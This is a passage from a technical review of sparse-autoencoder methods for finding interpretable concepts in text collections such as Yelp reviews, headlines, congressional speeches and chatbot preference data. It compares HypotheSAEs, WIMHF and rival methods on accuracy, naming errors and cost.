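The best names together explained 76% of the variation in star ratings (R² = 0.76), and the worst explained 61%. For 17 of the 20 features, the better-scoring name also predicted ratings better on its own. For the billing feature, the good name had an R² of 0.10 and the poor one 0.003. Both vocabularies describe the same features, so a predictor that used the feature activations directly would have been equally accurate with either.

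GPT-4o-mini produced both the F1 scores and the final annotations, so a name that is easy for it to apply will tend to do well on both, whether or not that name describes the feature better.

The result justifies choosing among candidates by F1, but it also shows how little poor names can reduce accuracy. The second vocabulary used the worst of ten attempts for every feature and still kept four fifths of the explained variation. Its R² of 0.61 was even slightly higher than the 0.58 for the names from NLParam. A firm that saw only the 0.61 would have no reason to suspect its names. Reviews are repetitive, and one from an annoyed customer usually fits several names, so the other names make up for much of what a bad one misses.

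### Where the accuracy goes

To find out which step loses the most, Movva and colleagues predicted each outcome four times: from the raw embeddings, from all the SAE activations, from the activations of the twenty selected features, and from the annotations of the twenty names.

| Collection | Step with the largest loss | Size of the loss | Possible causes | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy headlines | Embeddings to all SAE features | 0.08 AUC | Too few texts, or too small an SAE | More texts (a larger SAE didn't help) |
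| Yelp reviews | Twenty activations to twenty annotated names | 0.06 R² | Wrong names, a poor annotator, or the yes-or-no format | Better names or a stronger annotator |
| Speeches in Congress | All SAE features to twenty | The only loss | Twenty features are too few | More features |

The firm can use the comparison to decide where to put its effort. Better names would have helped little with the headlines, because most of the information was lost before naming began. If the final annotations predict about as well as the embeddings, there may be nothing more to find in the collection.

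A loss at the naming step, as with Yelp, has several possible causes, which the firm can separate with two more regressions. The first replaces each activation with a yes or no for whether the feature fires. Any loss here comes from the format, since no name is involved yet. The second uses a stronger model to annotate the reviews from the same names. If the predictions improve, GPT-4o-mini caused some of the loss. Any remaining loss is probably due to the names. The total loss for Yelp was only 0.06, so the names may account for very little of it.

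A small loss doesn't show that the names are right. GPT-4o-mini, the annotator, reads the whole text, so its answers can contain information about the outcome that the feature doesn't have. The loss at the naming step is therefore the information the names lose minus the information the annotator adds. For the speeches there was no loss at this step, which Movva and colleagues take as a sign that the names fit their features very well. They may be right, but one of the names is "criticizes Republican leadership or policies", and a model that can judge this can usually tell the speaker's party, regardless of where the feature fires.

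### Wrong names that predict well

Proposition 3.1 guarantees that a name that fits its feature closely predicts about as well as the feature does, but a name can predict well without fitting the feature at all. Suppose the firm has 10,000 reviews, of which 2,500 have low ratings. A feature fires on billing disputes, and GPT-4o names it "criticizes the staff" because people who argue over a bill often also complain about the waiter. The name fits 300 of the 500 reviews on which the feature fires, and 1,700 on which it doesn't.

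| | Feature | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews on which it fires, or that fit it | 500 | 2,000 |
| Low ratings among these | 90% | 90% |
| Low ratings among the rest | 22% | 9% |
| Separation score | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Share of variation explained | 12% | 56% |

The name has a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 0.6 for the feature it is supposed to describe, yet it predicts low ratings much better than the feature does. It would pass the significance test on held-out reviews and make the whole vocabulary more accurate. Reviews that criticise the staff do have lower ratings, so the hypothesis is true. But the vocabulary no longer includes billing disputes, and the firm might retrain its waiters when it needed to fix the card machine.

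GPT-4o-mini seems to apply the name about restaurant policies to many reviews that are merely angry. The annotations for this name explain 53% of the variation in stars. If ratings were spread evenly from one to five stars, a name with that R² and a gap of 2.37 stars between the reviews it fits and the rest would have to fit about a quarter of all reviews. The average feature in the Yelp dictionary can fire on at most 3.1%. Even if this one fired three times as often, the precision of its name would be below 0.4. Other Yelp names show the same pattern. Six of the fifteen significant names each explain between 44% and 61% of the variation, but all twenty names together explain only 76%, so the annotations must overlap heavily.

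The more accurate vocabulary can be the less useful one. HypoGeniC was the only method to beat HypotheSAEs on Yelp, with an R² of 0.78 against 0.76. Its best predictors included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which alone explains 67% of the variation. Movva and colleagues note that this essentially restates the rating. The risk is greatest when the outcome is almost explicit in the text, as ratings are in reviews. A headline doesn't show how many people clicked on it, so the name of a headline feature can't restate the outcome.

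The firm can catch these cases by checking whether each name's annotations agree with the feature and whether they predict the rating.

| | Annotations predict the rating | Annotations don't predict the rating |
|---|---|---|
| They agree with the feature | Keep the name | Drop it; the feature probably looked predictive by chance |
| They disagree with the feature | Keep it as a separate hypothesis, and name the feature again | Name the feature again |

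When the annotations are predictive but disagree with the feature, an accuracy check alone would pass the name, even though the vocabulary would still lack the concept that the regression selected.

A name can fit its feature well and still only restate the rating, and measuring agreement won't detect this. To check for it, the firm can have GPT-4o-mini annotate every held-out review for "is a negative review" and add the answers to the regression as an extra column. If a name keeps a significant weight with this column included, it carries information about the restaurant beyond whether the customer was unhappy.

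## Whether the method finds concepts nobody listed

A manager could list twenty likely concepts in an afternoon and have GPT-4o-mini annotate the reviews for them, so an SAE is worth the extra trouble only if it finds concepts that such a list would miss. Most of the evidence that it does comes from Movva and colleagues' comparisons of HypotheSAEs with three other methods. SAEs did poorly in large evaluations by other groups, but those evaluations mainly tested whether SAE features help with a concept that someone has already chosen.

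### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

In *Position* (2026), the version of their 2025 paper published at the machine learning conference ICML, Peng, Movva and colleagues attribute the mixed record to whether the concept is given in advance. It is given in detection ("does this text mention dogs?"), in steering ("make the model's answers less sycophantic"), and in attempts to remove a model's knowledge of a subject such as biosecurity. In hypothesis generation, the task is to find the concept. They argue that the negative results all come from tasks where the concept is given, and that SAEs are strong in hypothesis generation.

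"Unknown" here means only that the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. An editor knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

Peng and colleagues explain why SAEs do worse than other methods at classification and steering. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier that uses the features has less to work with. In steering, the main alternative is an instruction in the prompt, which developers train language models to follow. But neither a classifier on the activations nor a prompt can list concepts that nobody has named. An SAE supplies a list short enough for a regression to select from.

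They also argue that unreliable features can still be used to discover concepts. Once a concept has a name, the researcher can annotate the texts for it and ignore the activations. If a feature fires on only half of the headlines that mention surprise, a detector built on that feature misses the other half, but annotating the headlines for surprise would find them.

This argument covers only the features that the regression selects. Absorption can leave a feature too weak for the regression to select, and then nobody names it. Annotation can't reveal the omission, because it only tests whether the proposed hypotheses are true.

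Peng and colleagues' other example of discovery comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, a feature for words that rhyme with "it" was active, and so was one for "rabbit", which later ended the line. The model had apparently planned its rhyme, and Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the features. Hardly anyone would have thought to test for "rabbit" beforehand. But the example concerns a model's internal activations, so it offers little evidence about finding concepts in a collection of reviews.

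### Detecting concepts in 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each text they took the internal activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token and trained two kinds of classifier:

- The baselines read the activations directly. There were five types, from logistic regression to small neural networks.
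- The SAE classifiers read only the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

Reporting the best test result from many SAEs would have favoured the SAEs, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods by their AUC on validation data. For each of 113 tasks, they picked the best method from the baselines alone, then from the baselines and SAE classifiers together, and compared the test AUC of the two choices. With plenty of training data, the second choice was an SAE classifier on 14 tasks, and average test AUC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

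SAE classifiers brought no average gain when training examples were few or one class was rare. They did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts. The researchers had expected features that resemble concepts to help most in difficult conditions like these.

A feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on their French translations. It hardly responds to the phrase in other languages, so "mentions a living room" would be a good name for it on an English collection but a wrong one on a French collection.

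Kantamneni and colleagues also tried two uses that come close to discovery and are harder to fit into Peng and colleagues' scheme. The first used CoLA, a collection of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many sentences that were labelled grammatical but triggered this feature turned out to be ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000, although some of those votes may be wrong too.

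The second involved telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature that fires mainly on punctuation reached a suspiciously high AUC of 0.82. The researchers found that the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

In both cases they then got the same insight without an SAE, so SAEs are not the only way to make such discoveries. Ordinary logistic regression contradicted many of the same CoLA labels. When they applied the regression for detecting machine-written text to 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

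Still, the researchers found both faults through SAE features and tried logistic regression afterwards, when they knew what to look for. They also point out that a single classifier can show only the most relevant property, and a rather coarse one, whereas an SAE separates several. With restaurant reviews, a regression on the raw embeddings would rank the reviews from furious to delighted, and a manager who read the two ends of that ranking would learn only that unhappy customers give low ratings.

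### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from published descriptions of SAE features. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed each concept, and the unsteered Gemma model wrote ordinary texts for comparison. The detection test also included difficult negatives that use a related word in another sense, such as a text about river banks for a concept about banking.

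To test steering, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the concept while it responded to everyday instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets zero.

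Wu and colleagues found that prompting was best at steering, followed by finetuning. Methods that use the activations directly were best at detection, including one that subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of those with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

The list of concepts consisted of names, with all the faults that names can have. If a language model had described a feature wrongly, raising that feature would have no reason to produce the stated concept, and the failure would look like a failure of the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the earlier test had not done SAEs justice. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags that people had attached to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, in these steps:

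1. They recorded the share of tokens in each post on which a feature fires, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold.
2. They scored every pair of feature and tag with an F1 that treats each tag as if it applied to one post in a thousand, whatever its real frequency. Even a low rate of false matches then lowers the score.
3. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

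With features chosen this way, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a light form of finetuning, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a partial rebuttal, which seems right. They improved the labels and kept only the most promising features, so their result applies to the best-matched features, not typical ones.

The tags also come from a list written in advance, so the procedure can't find concepts outside it. It does weaken the idea that SAEs fail on known concepts simply because the concepts are known, since part of the failure seems to have come from poor names. Hypothesis generation depends on names as well. The scoring formula would be useful to the firm, because an F1 score adjusted to a low frequency would show when a name fits many reviews that don't activate a rare feature.

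### Objections to the distinction

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could accept their distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones, but still think that the important problems, such as steering a model away from harmful behaviour, start from known concepts. For that critic, successes in discovery would not justify spending more on SAEs. Peng and colleagues answer that many open questions in the social and health sciences start without a known concept.

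The other reply is that the distinction between known and unknown concepts is too sharp, because SAEs may be useful for known concepts too. Peng and colleagues accept this possibility and cite newer results in which SAEs do well, especially when cost matters.

Other researchers drew a more negative conclusion from the probing and steering results. According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would lower the priority of SAE research. But Neel Nanda, the senior author of the study of 113 tasks, also co-authored the toolkit by Jiang and colleagues, which uses SAE features to explore collections of text. His two papers are consistent with the distinction Peng and colleagues draw.

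Another objection is that logistic regression and prompting with a stated concept are weak baselines for discovery, since they aren't designed to list concepts. The case for SAEs depends on how they compare with two methods that do list concepts: topic clustering, and a language model that reads examples and proposes hypotheses.

### Tests with planted topics

To measure whether a method finds the concepts that matter, researchers have to know what those concepts are. So Movva and colleagues used texts that people had already sorted into topics. After removing topics with fewer than 100 texts, they had about 12,000 Wikipedia articles in 69 topics and about 21,000 US Congress bills in 70 topics.

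In the Wiki-5 test, the outcome was 1 if an article belonged to any of the five most common topics and 0 otherwise. Each method saw only the texts and this outcome, and had to return five hypotheses. A perfect method would return the five topics. Wiki-15 worked the same way with the fifteen most common topics, and Bills with the five most common bill topics.

Scoring requires deciding which hypothesis belongs to which topic. GPT-4o-mini annotated 2,000 held-out texts with each hypothesis, and Movva and colleagues computed the correlation between every set of annotations and every topic. They then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Two invented hypotheses and topics show why the pairing can't simply start with the best match:

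| | Topic: battles | Topic: warships |
|---|---|---|
| "is about a naval battle" | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "is about a war on land" | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Pairing the naval hypothesis with battles, its best match, leaves the land war hypothesis with warships, for a total of 0.7. Pairing the naval hypothesis with warships and the land war hypothesis with battles gives a total of 1.0. Each topic can be paired with only one hypothesis, so if a method returns the same idea twice, the second copy gets a poor match.

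For each pair, Movva and colleagues computed the F1 between the annotations and the real topic. They also had GPT-4o judge whether the two descriptions meant the same thing (1), were related (0.5), or were unrelated (0). Finally, they measured how well all the annotations together predicted the outcome.

| Test | Measure | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-5 | F1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
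| | Similar meaning | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| | AUC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Wiki-15 | F1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| | Similar meaning | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| | AUC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Bills | F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| | Similar meaning | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| | AUC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

HypotheSAEs has the best score in eight of the nine rows. Its wide lead over NLParam and HypoGeniC is probably due partly to the design of the test. Those two methods look for properties that separate the positive texts from the rest, but the positive texts cover unrelated topics, such as *The Simpsons* and Atlantic storms, that share no such property. A star rating is an easier target for them because low-rated reviews have something in common.

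BERTopic, which groups texts by subject, is the more serious competitor. On Wiki-5 it returned several hypotheses about state highways and none about battles. On the bills it nearly tied the SAE on F1, and its descriptions were closer in meaning to the real topics. With only about 100 held-out bills in each topic, the F1 difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. Changing the rating of one of five hypotheses from "related" to "the same" would account for the 0.10 gap in similarity of meaning. For a collection where subject matter is what counts, the tests give little reason to prefer an SAE.

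The share of the planted topics that HypotheSAEs found depends on what counts as finding one. These are its Wiki-5 results:

| Topic set by Wikipedia's editors | Hypothesis | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| *Simpsons* episodes | episodes of *The Simpsons* | 0.92 |
| Roads in the northeastern United States | a New York State Route | 0.71 |
| Atlantic tropical cyclones | hurricanes or tropical storms | 0.52 |
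| Performers, groups and composers | a rock band or a musical act | 0.39 |
| Battles since 1800 | a historical battle | 0.36 |

Coverage of the five topics is 100% if a hypothesis only has to be related to its topic, 60% if it needs an F1 above 0.5, and 40% if GPT-4o must judge that it has the same meaning. A related hypothesis would be enough for a manager who only needs a hint, since "a historical battle" points to the right articles. A concept bottleneck uses the annotations directly, so a low F1 would hurt it.

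### Why rare concepts went untested

The planted topics were always the most common ones. The five in Wiki-5 have about 350 articles each, or 3% of the collection, and the five in Bills have about 1,000 bills each. These topics are specific, as Movva and colleagues intended, but topics with hundreds of examples are the easiest for an SAE to learn.

The SAEs also had too few features to give each topic its own. The Wiki-5 SAE had 32 features for 69 topics, and the other two tests used 64 features for 69 and 70 topics. Movva and colleagues chose these sizes because SAEs of these sizes best predicted the outcome on validation texts, and the outcome depended only on the common topics. A good result therefore shows that the method finds a few large concepts, but not whether it would find a small one.

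The same design could test whether the method finds rare concepts if the outcome depended on the least common topics. The firm could use any label it already has. For example, if its staff have recorded which reviews mention an allergic reaction, it could set the outcome to 1 for those reviews and a few other rare groups, run the whole pipeline, and count how many of the groups the pipeline names.

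### Results on headlines, reviews and speeches

Because nobody knows the right answers for real outcomes, Movva and colleagues had each method produce twenty hypotheses for each collection and counted how many passed the significance test on held-out texts. They also measured how well the twenty hypotheses together predicted the outcome.

| | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
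| Significant: headlines | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Significant: Yelp reviews | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Significant: speeches | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Significant in total, out of 60 | 45 | 23 | 24 | 20 |
| AUC, headlines | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| R², Yelp reviews | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| AUC, speeches | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The paper's main result is the total of 45 against 24, 23 and 20, and much of that lead comes from the headlines. BERTopic probably did badly there because the two headlines in a pair describe the same article and so usually fall into the same topic. That explanation doesn't apply to NLParam and HypoGeniC, which found only five and three there.

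The number of significant names overstates the practical difference because it doesn't measure how much they improve prediction. On headlines, HypotheSAEs had three times as many significant names as NLParam, but its AUC was only 0.03 higher. Most of the headline names, used alone, have an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58, barely above guessing.

HypoGeniC predicts Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs does, although it worked from 20,000 reviews instead of 200,000. But its names nearly restate the rating, and some nearly duplicate each other. For example, two of its twelve significant names express disappointment with the overall experience. HypoGeniC would be a reasonable choice for a firm that only wanted to predict ratings, but HypotheSAEs names like "mentions dishonest or unethical business practices by the establishment" are more useful to a firm that wants to know what to fix.

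None of the fifteen significant HypotheSAEs names for Yelp mentions waiting time, which most managers would list first, but four or five are versions of rude staff. All three rival methods found waiting time in some form. HypoGeniC's version, about long waits for food or service, is associated with ratings 1.94 stars lower and explains 30% of the variation in ratings. BERTopic also found delivery problems and restaurants that were closed or had posted the wrong hours.

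The dictionary may well contain a feature for long waits. The lasso could have dropped it because angry reviews about staff often mention waiting too. A list of discovered concepts doesn't necessarily include the obvious ones, so the firm should also annotate the reviews with the manager's own list and put both lists in one regression.

The significance tests also depend on GPT-4o-mini. The instruction to answer "no" when uncertain should reduce false matches. The *Simpsons* result suggests that the model applies a clear factual name accurately, but Movva and colleagues had no human labels to check its accuracy on a judgement such as "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff". All four methods use the same annotator, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single result. It is most reliable for the headlines, where the text doesn't reveal the outcome as an angry review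 does.

### What the methods cost

Movva and colleagues recorded the time and the model fees for finding hypotheses in the congressional speeches, at OpenAI's prices in January 2025.

| Method | Time | Tokens read or written by GPT-4o-mini | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 18 minutes | 7 million | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs, one unscored name per feature | 8 minutes | almost none | $0.15 |
| BERTopic | 3 minutes | almost none | $0.19 |
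| HypoGeniC | 9.6 hours | 72 million | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 15 hours | 414 million | $69.92 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC are slow because a language model has to annotate every training text to judge a hypothesis, so Movva and colleagues limited both to 20,000 speeches and gave HypotheSAEs all 114,000. That limit was still well above the 200 examples HypoGeniC's developers had used in their own experiments and the 4,748 NLParam's had used.

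The table excludes the cost of the final check on held-out speeches. Annotating 12,000 speeches with twenty names takes 240,000 judgements, twenty times as many as HypotheSAEs uses to score its candidate names. At the same price per judgement, this costs about $23 for any of the methods. With this included, HypotheSAEs would cost roughly $24, HypoGeniC $34 and NLParam $93. HypotheSAEs is then only modestly cheaper than HypoGeniC, though still much cheaper than NLParam, and the difference in time remains.

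### Comparisons with earlier studies

For the two collections that others had studied closely, Movva and colleagues checked whether earlier researchers had already published the concepts. They put the earlier findings and the newly named concepts in one regression.

For the speeches, the earlier findings were 300 phrases that Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy identified, half typical of Republicans and half of Democrats. Counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant, and adding those raised the AUC to 0.74. With the phrases included, 28 of the 33 stayed significant.

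The names are also easier to understand than the phrases. "Oil companies" became "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", which makes clear that the speakers were against them. But a political scientist would hardly be surprised that Democrats criticize oil companies or tax breaks for the wealthy. The result shows that the names contain information the phrases lack, though it doesn't show that they are new to people who study Congress.

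The headlines provide a harder test, because Batista and Ross had already used a language model to generate hypotheses about them. Their five hypotheses, which they had checked with human annotators, predicted the winning headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the fifteen significant names from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all fifteen stayed significant. The twenty HypotheSAEs names alone reached 0.69, so the five older hypotheses seem to add almost nothing to the new ones. This is good evidence of wider coverage, although twenty names should cover more than five anyway.

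The names also make some earlier findings about headlines more precise. Robertson and colleagues found that negative words increase clicks and positive words reduce them. With the concepts HypotheSAEs names, describing a situation that evokes discomfort or embarrassment raises a headline's chance of winning by 16 percentage points, and mentioning an initiative that helps a community lowers it by the same amount. An editor can act on these concepts more easily than on a count of negative words.

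None of these comparisons had people judge whether the names were novel or useful. Peng and colleagues write that raters found HypotheSAEs' hypotheses more helpful than those of other methods, but the results above come from regressions and language models. Xu and colleagues had outside experts rate some names, but only to compare ways of selecting features.

### Older models, and a weaker one for HypoGeniC

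All these comparisons used language models from 2024. GPT-4o proposed the hypotheses for every method except HypoGeniC, which used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the default in its code. HypoGeniC's poor results may therefore be partly due to the smaller model rather than the approach. The smaller model also makes its score on the Yelp ratings more impressive.

A stronger language model should help all four methods, but it should help HypoGeniC more than HypotheSAEs. HypoGeniC uses the language model for everything, while HypotheSAEs uses it only to write and apply names for features that the SAE has already found. Movva and colleagues' main argument against asking a language model directly was that it can read only a few examples at a time and reasons poorly about them. Both limits have since eased, so the advantage they measured may have shrunk, but we can't tell by how much from their results.

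HypotheSAEs' cost advantage has changed less, because NLParam and HypoGeniC would still have to annotate every training text, however good the model is. Cheaper models reduce costs for every method, but HypotheSAEs still needs far fewer judgements.

### What limits coverage at each step

A concept that matters to customers can be lost at any of the four steps before it reaches the manager, and no later step would show that it was missing.

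| Step | How a concept is lost | Example | What the firm can try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The vector doesn't record it | One remark about parking in a long review | Embed paragraphs separately |
| Dictionary | No feature represents it | 32 features for 69 Wikipedia topics | Train a larger SAE, or a second one |
| Number kept | The regression drops its feature | No name for waiting time on Yelp | Keep 100 features instead of 20 |
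| Name | The name covers only part of it | New York State Routes for all northeastern roads | Name each feature from a wider range of texts |

The embedding limits which concepts the method can find, because no later step can restore information it leaves out. The firm can estimate how much information about a known concept the embeddings lose by training a classifier to detect that concept from them, but it can't do this for a concept it has never thought of. Splitting long reviews into paragraphs would give a passing remark a larger share of its vector, but each paragraph would then be labeled with a star rating that applies to the whole review.

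The dictionary limits how many concepts the method can find and how rare they can be. More features help only if there are enough texts to train them, and there were probably too few headlines. Keeping more of the dictionary's features adds names, but these become less reliable as the list grows. On the speeches, 75% of the names passed the test in the list of twenty and only a third did in the list of a hundred, although the threshold may have been stricter for the longer list.

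For Yelp, the cheapest way to look for the missing concept of waiting times would be to keep more features. Naming 100 features costs about six dollars, roughly five times as much as naming 20. But the manager would have a longer list to read, with more near-duplicates, and might miss waiting times among thirty complaints about staff.

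## Findings in preference data, model outputs and machine-written text

Restaurant reviews already come with an outcome that a manager understands. Researchers have since applied named features to texts where it is less clear what to look for: pairs of chatbot responses that people have ranked, the outputs of competing language models, and documents that a machine may have written. All three uses revealed properties that nobody had listed beforehand, but some of the findings depend on the feature names much more than others do.

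### What people reward in chatbot responses

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, in which each record contains a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response a person preferred. A reward model is a network trained to predict that preference, but it can be accurate without showing the reasons for it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes WIMHF, a method meant to find those reasons. Movva and Pierson, who helped develop WIMHF, also worked on HypotheSAEs.

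HypotheSAEs trains its SAE on single headlines and subtracts the activations of each pair afterwards. WIMHF subtracts first:

    d = embedding of response A − embedding of response B

It then trains a separate SAE on these differences for each dataset, with only 32 features, of which four are active for the average pair. Activations can be negative, so a value of +2 for "uses emojis" means response A has more emojis, −2 means response B does, and zero means the pair doesn't differ in this way. When Movva and colleagues kept the usual ReLU step, which removes negative values, the SAE learned many concepts twice, once for each response.

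To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five response pairs that strongly activate it and describes how the responses differ. GPT-5 does this five times per feature. For each candidate name, GPT-5-mini then reads 300 held-out pairs and decides which response fits the name better, or that neither does. The name's score is the correlation between these answers and the feature's activations. WIMHF keeps the best candidate and drops the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant.

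This is a low bar. With 300 pairs and 32 features to test, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and at that level the answers explain only about 3% of the variation in activation. The average correlation was 0.33. Even a perfect name would score below 1, because GPT-5-mini gives only three possible answers. But like the F1 in HypotheSAEs, the score leaves out texts on which the feature is inactive, here seven pairs in eight for the average feature. The SAE did better than simpler alternatives under the same procedure. On average, 19.6 of its 32 features passed, compared with 12.7 for the embedding coordinates with the highest variance and 4.9 for principal components.

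The seven datasets include votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, and upvotes on Reddit comments. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. The table below gives one influential feature for each dataset. The change in win rate is the difference between responses with more of the property and responses with less, holding length constant.

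| Dataset | Named features | Of these, predict the choice | Example | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | uses narrative prose, not lists | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | gives an informative answer instead of refusing | +44 |
| Reddit | 25 | 12 | gives concise, direct advice | +31 |
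| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 15 | uses coherent, fluent language | +43 |

Some findings don't require preference labels. The instructions for PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's responses all came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differ in subject matter. A model can only learn preferences about things that vary between the responses in its training data, so a developer could check what varies before paying people to rank the responses.

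### How much of the signal the features carry

Movva and colleagues predicted people's choices from the activations, from the full embeddings, and with a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. They report AUC for five datasets:

| | LMArena | Community Alignment | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.700 | 0.687 | 0.587 | 0.671 | 0.717 |
| Embeddings of the responses | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.647 | 0.674 | 0.770 |
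| Reward model | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.789 | 0.722 | 0.833 |
| Share of the reward model's gain over guessing that the features keep | 93% | 70% | 30% | 77% | 65% |

The average share is 67%, from about four active features per pair. HH-RLHF is the clear exception, and much of the loss there comes from the embeddings, which achieve only half of the reward model's gain. The embeddings leave out the prompt, for example. A regression that combined prompt and response embeddings did better on HH-RLHF but hardly any better on average.

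These predictions use only activations, but other tests use the feature names. Some people who ranked the Community Alignment responses had written down their reasons, which WIMHF did not use as input. A language model matched 60% of 5,000 such explanations to at least one of the four features active on the pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features. The high rate for inactive features suggests that the matching was generous, but the gap is large. Three outside machine learning researchers rated 47 predictive features and judged all of them clear and 41 helpful.

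Using 128 features instead of 32 didn't improve the predictions, but on Community Alignment it raised the number of distinct, well-named features from 24 to 72. A developer who wants to predict choices can stop at 32, but one looking for unexpected features may want more.

Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method, shows a language model individual pairs and asks it for the principles behind the choices. Across five datasets, 43 of WIMHF's 50 top features were significant predictors, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, when one regression included both lists, eight of Inverse Constitutional AI's principles were significant, compared with four of WIMHF's features.

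### Refusals, sustainability and bullet points

The most consequential finding concerns the refusal feature. Movva and colleagues read the response pairs where this feature was strongest and found that chatbots had correctly declined toxic requests, but voters had chosen the other response, which often complied.

The name "refuses user's request" fits the pairs where the feature is most active better than the rest. The feature is active on 16% of LMArena pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of all pairs. At least 45% of the pairs where the feature is active therefore contain no explicit refusal, so the 31-point drop applies to a broader mixture, perhaps including evasive or half-hearted answers.

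To make the repair, Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of the strongest pairs, so that the refusal counted as the preferred response, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the rest of the test changed by no more than the margin of error. Swapping many more labels would eventually reward unjustified refusals. The same correction moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 rating points in LMArena's ranking, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gained 112.

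In Community Alignment, responses that emphasise environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest that participants disliked sustainability advice they hadn't asked for. When someone asked for ideas for a formal outfit, for instance, the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the participants describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The feature's name is accurate but leaves out that nobody had asked for the advice. A reward model could learn to mark down sustainability even in answers to people who want to hear about it.

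To study personalisation, Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's weight varies between people. The weight for prose instead of lists averages −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42, by far the largest spread of any feature. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 18% of people have a positive weight and so prefer prose. Movva and colleagues then adjusted only this weight for each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. AUC on the person's other conversations rose by at most 1.1%. This gain is small, and a black-box method might achieve more, but if the features are named accurately, the developer can choose to personalise formatting and leave political content alone.

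### Comparing the outputs of several models

Jiang and colleagues have no preference labels. Their toolkit, which takes features from a large pretrained SAE, looks for properties that are more common in one set of texts than in others. They used it to ask what distinguishes one chatbot from its competitors, in these steps:

1. Each model answers the same 1,000 chat prompts.
2. For every feature, a program computes the share of each model's answers in which it fires, and subtracts the highest share among the other models from the target model's share.
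3. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes new names for the 200 features with the largest differences, then condenses them into at most ten hypotheses.
4. A language model reads every answer and judges whether each hypothesis applies. A hypothesis passes if the target model's share is more than one percentage point higher.

In both baselines, a language model compares the models' answers to each prompt and lists the differences. One baseline then summarises these lists, and the other clusters them.

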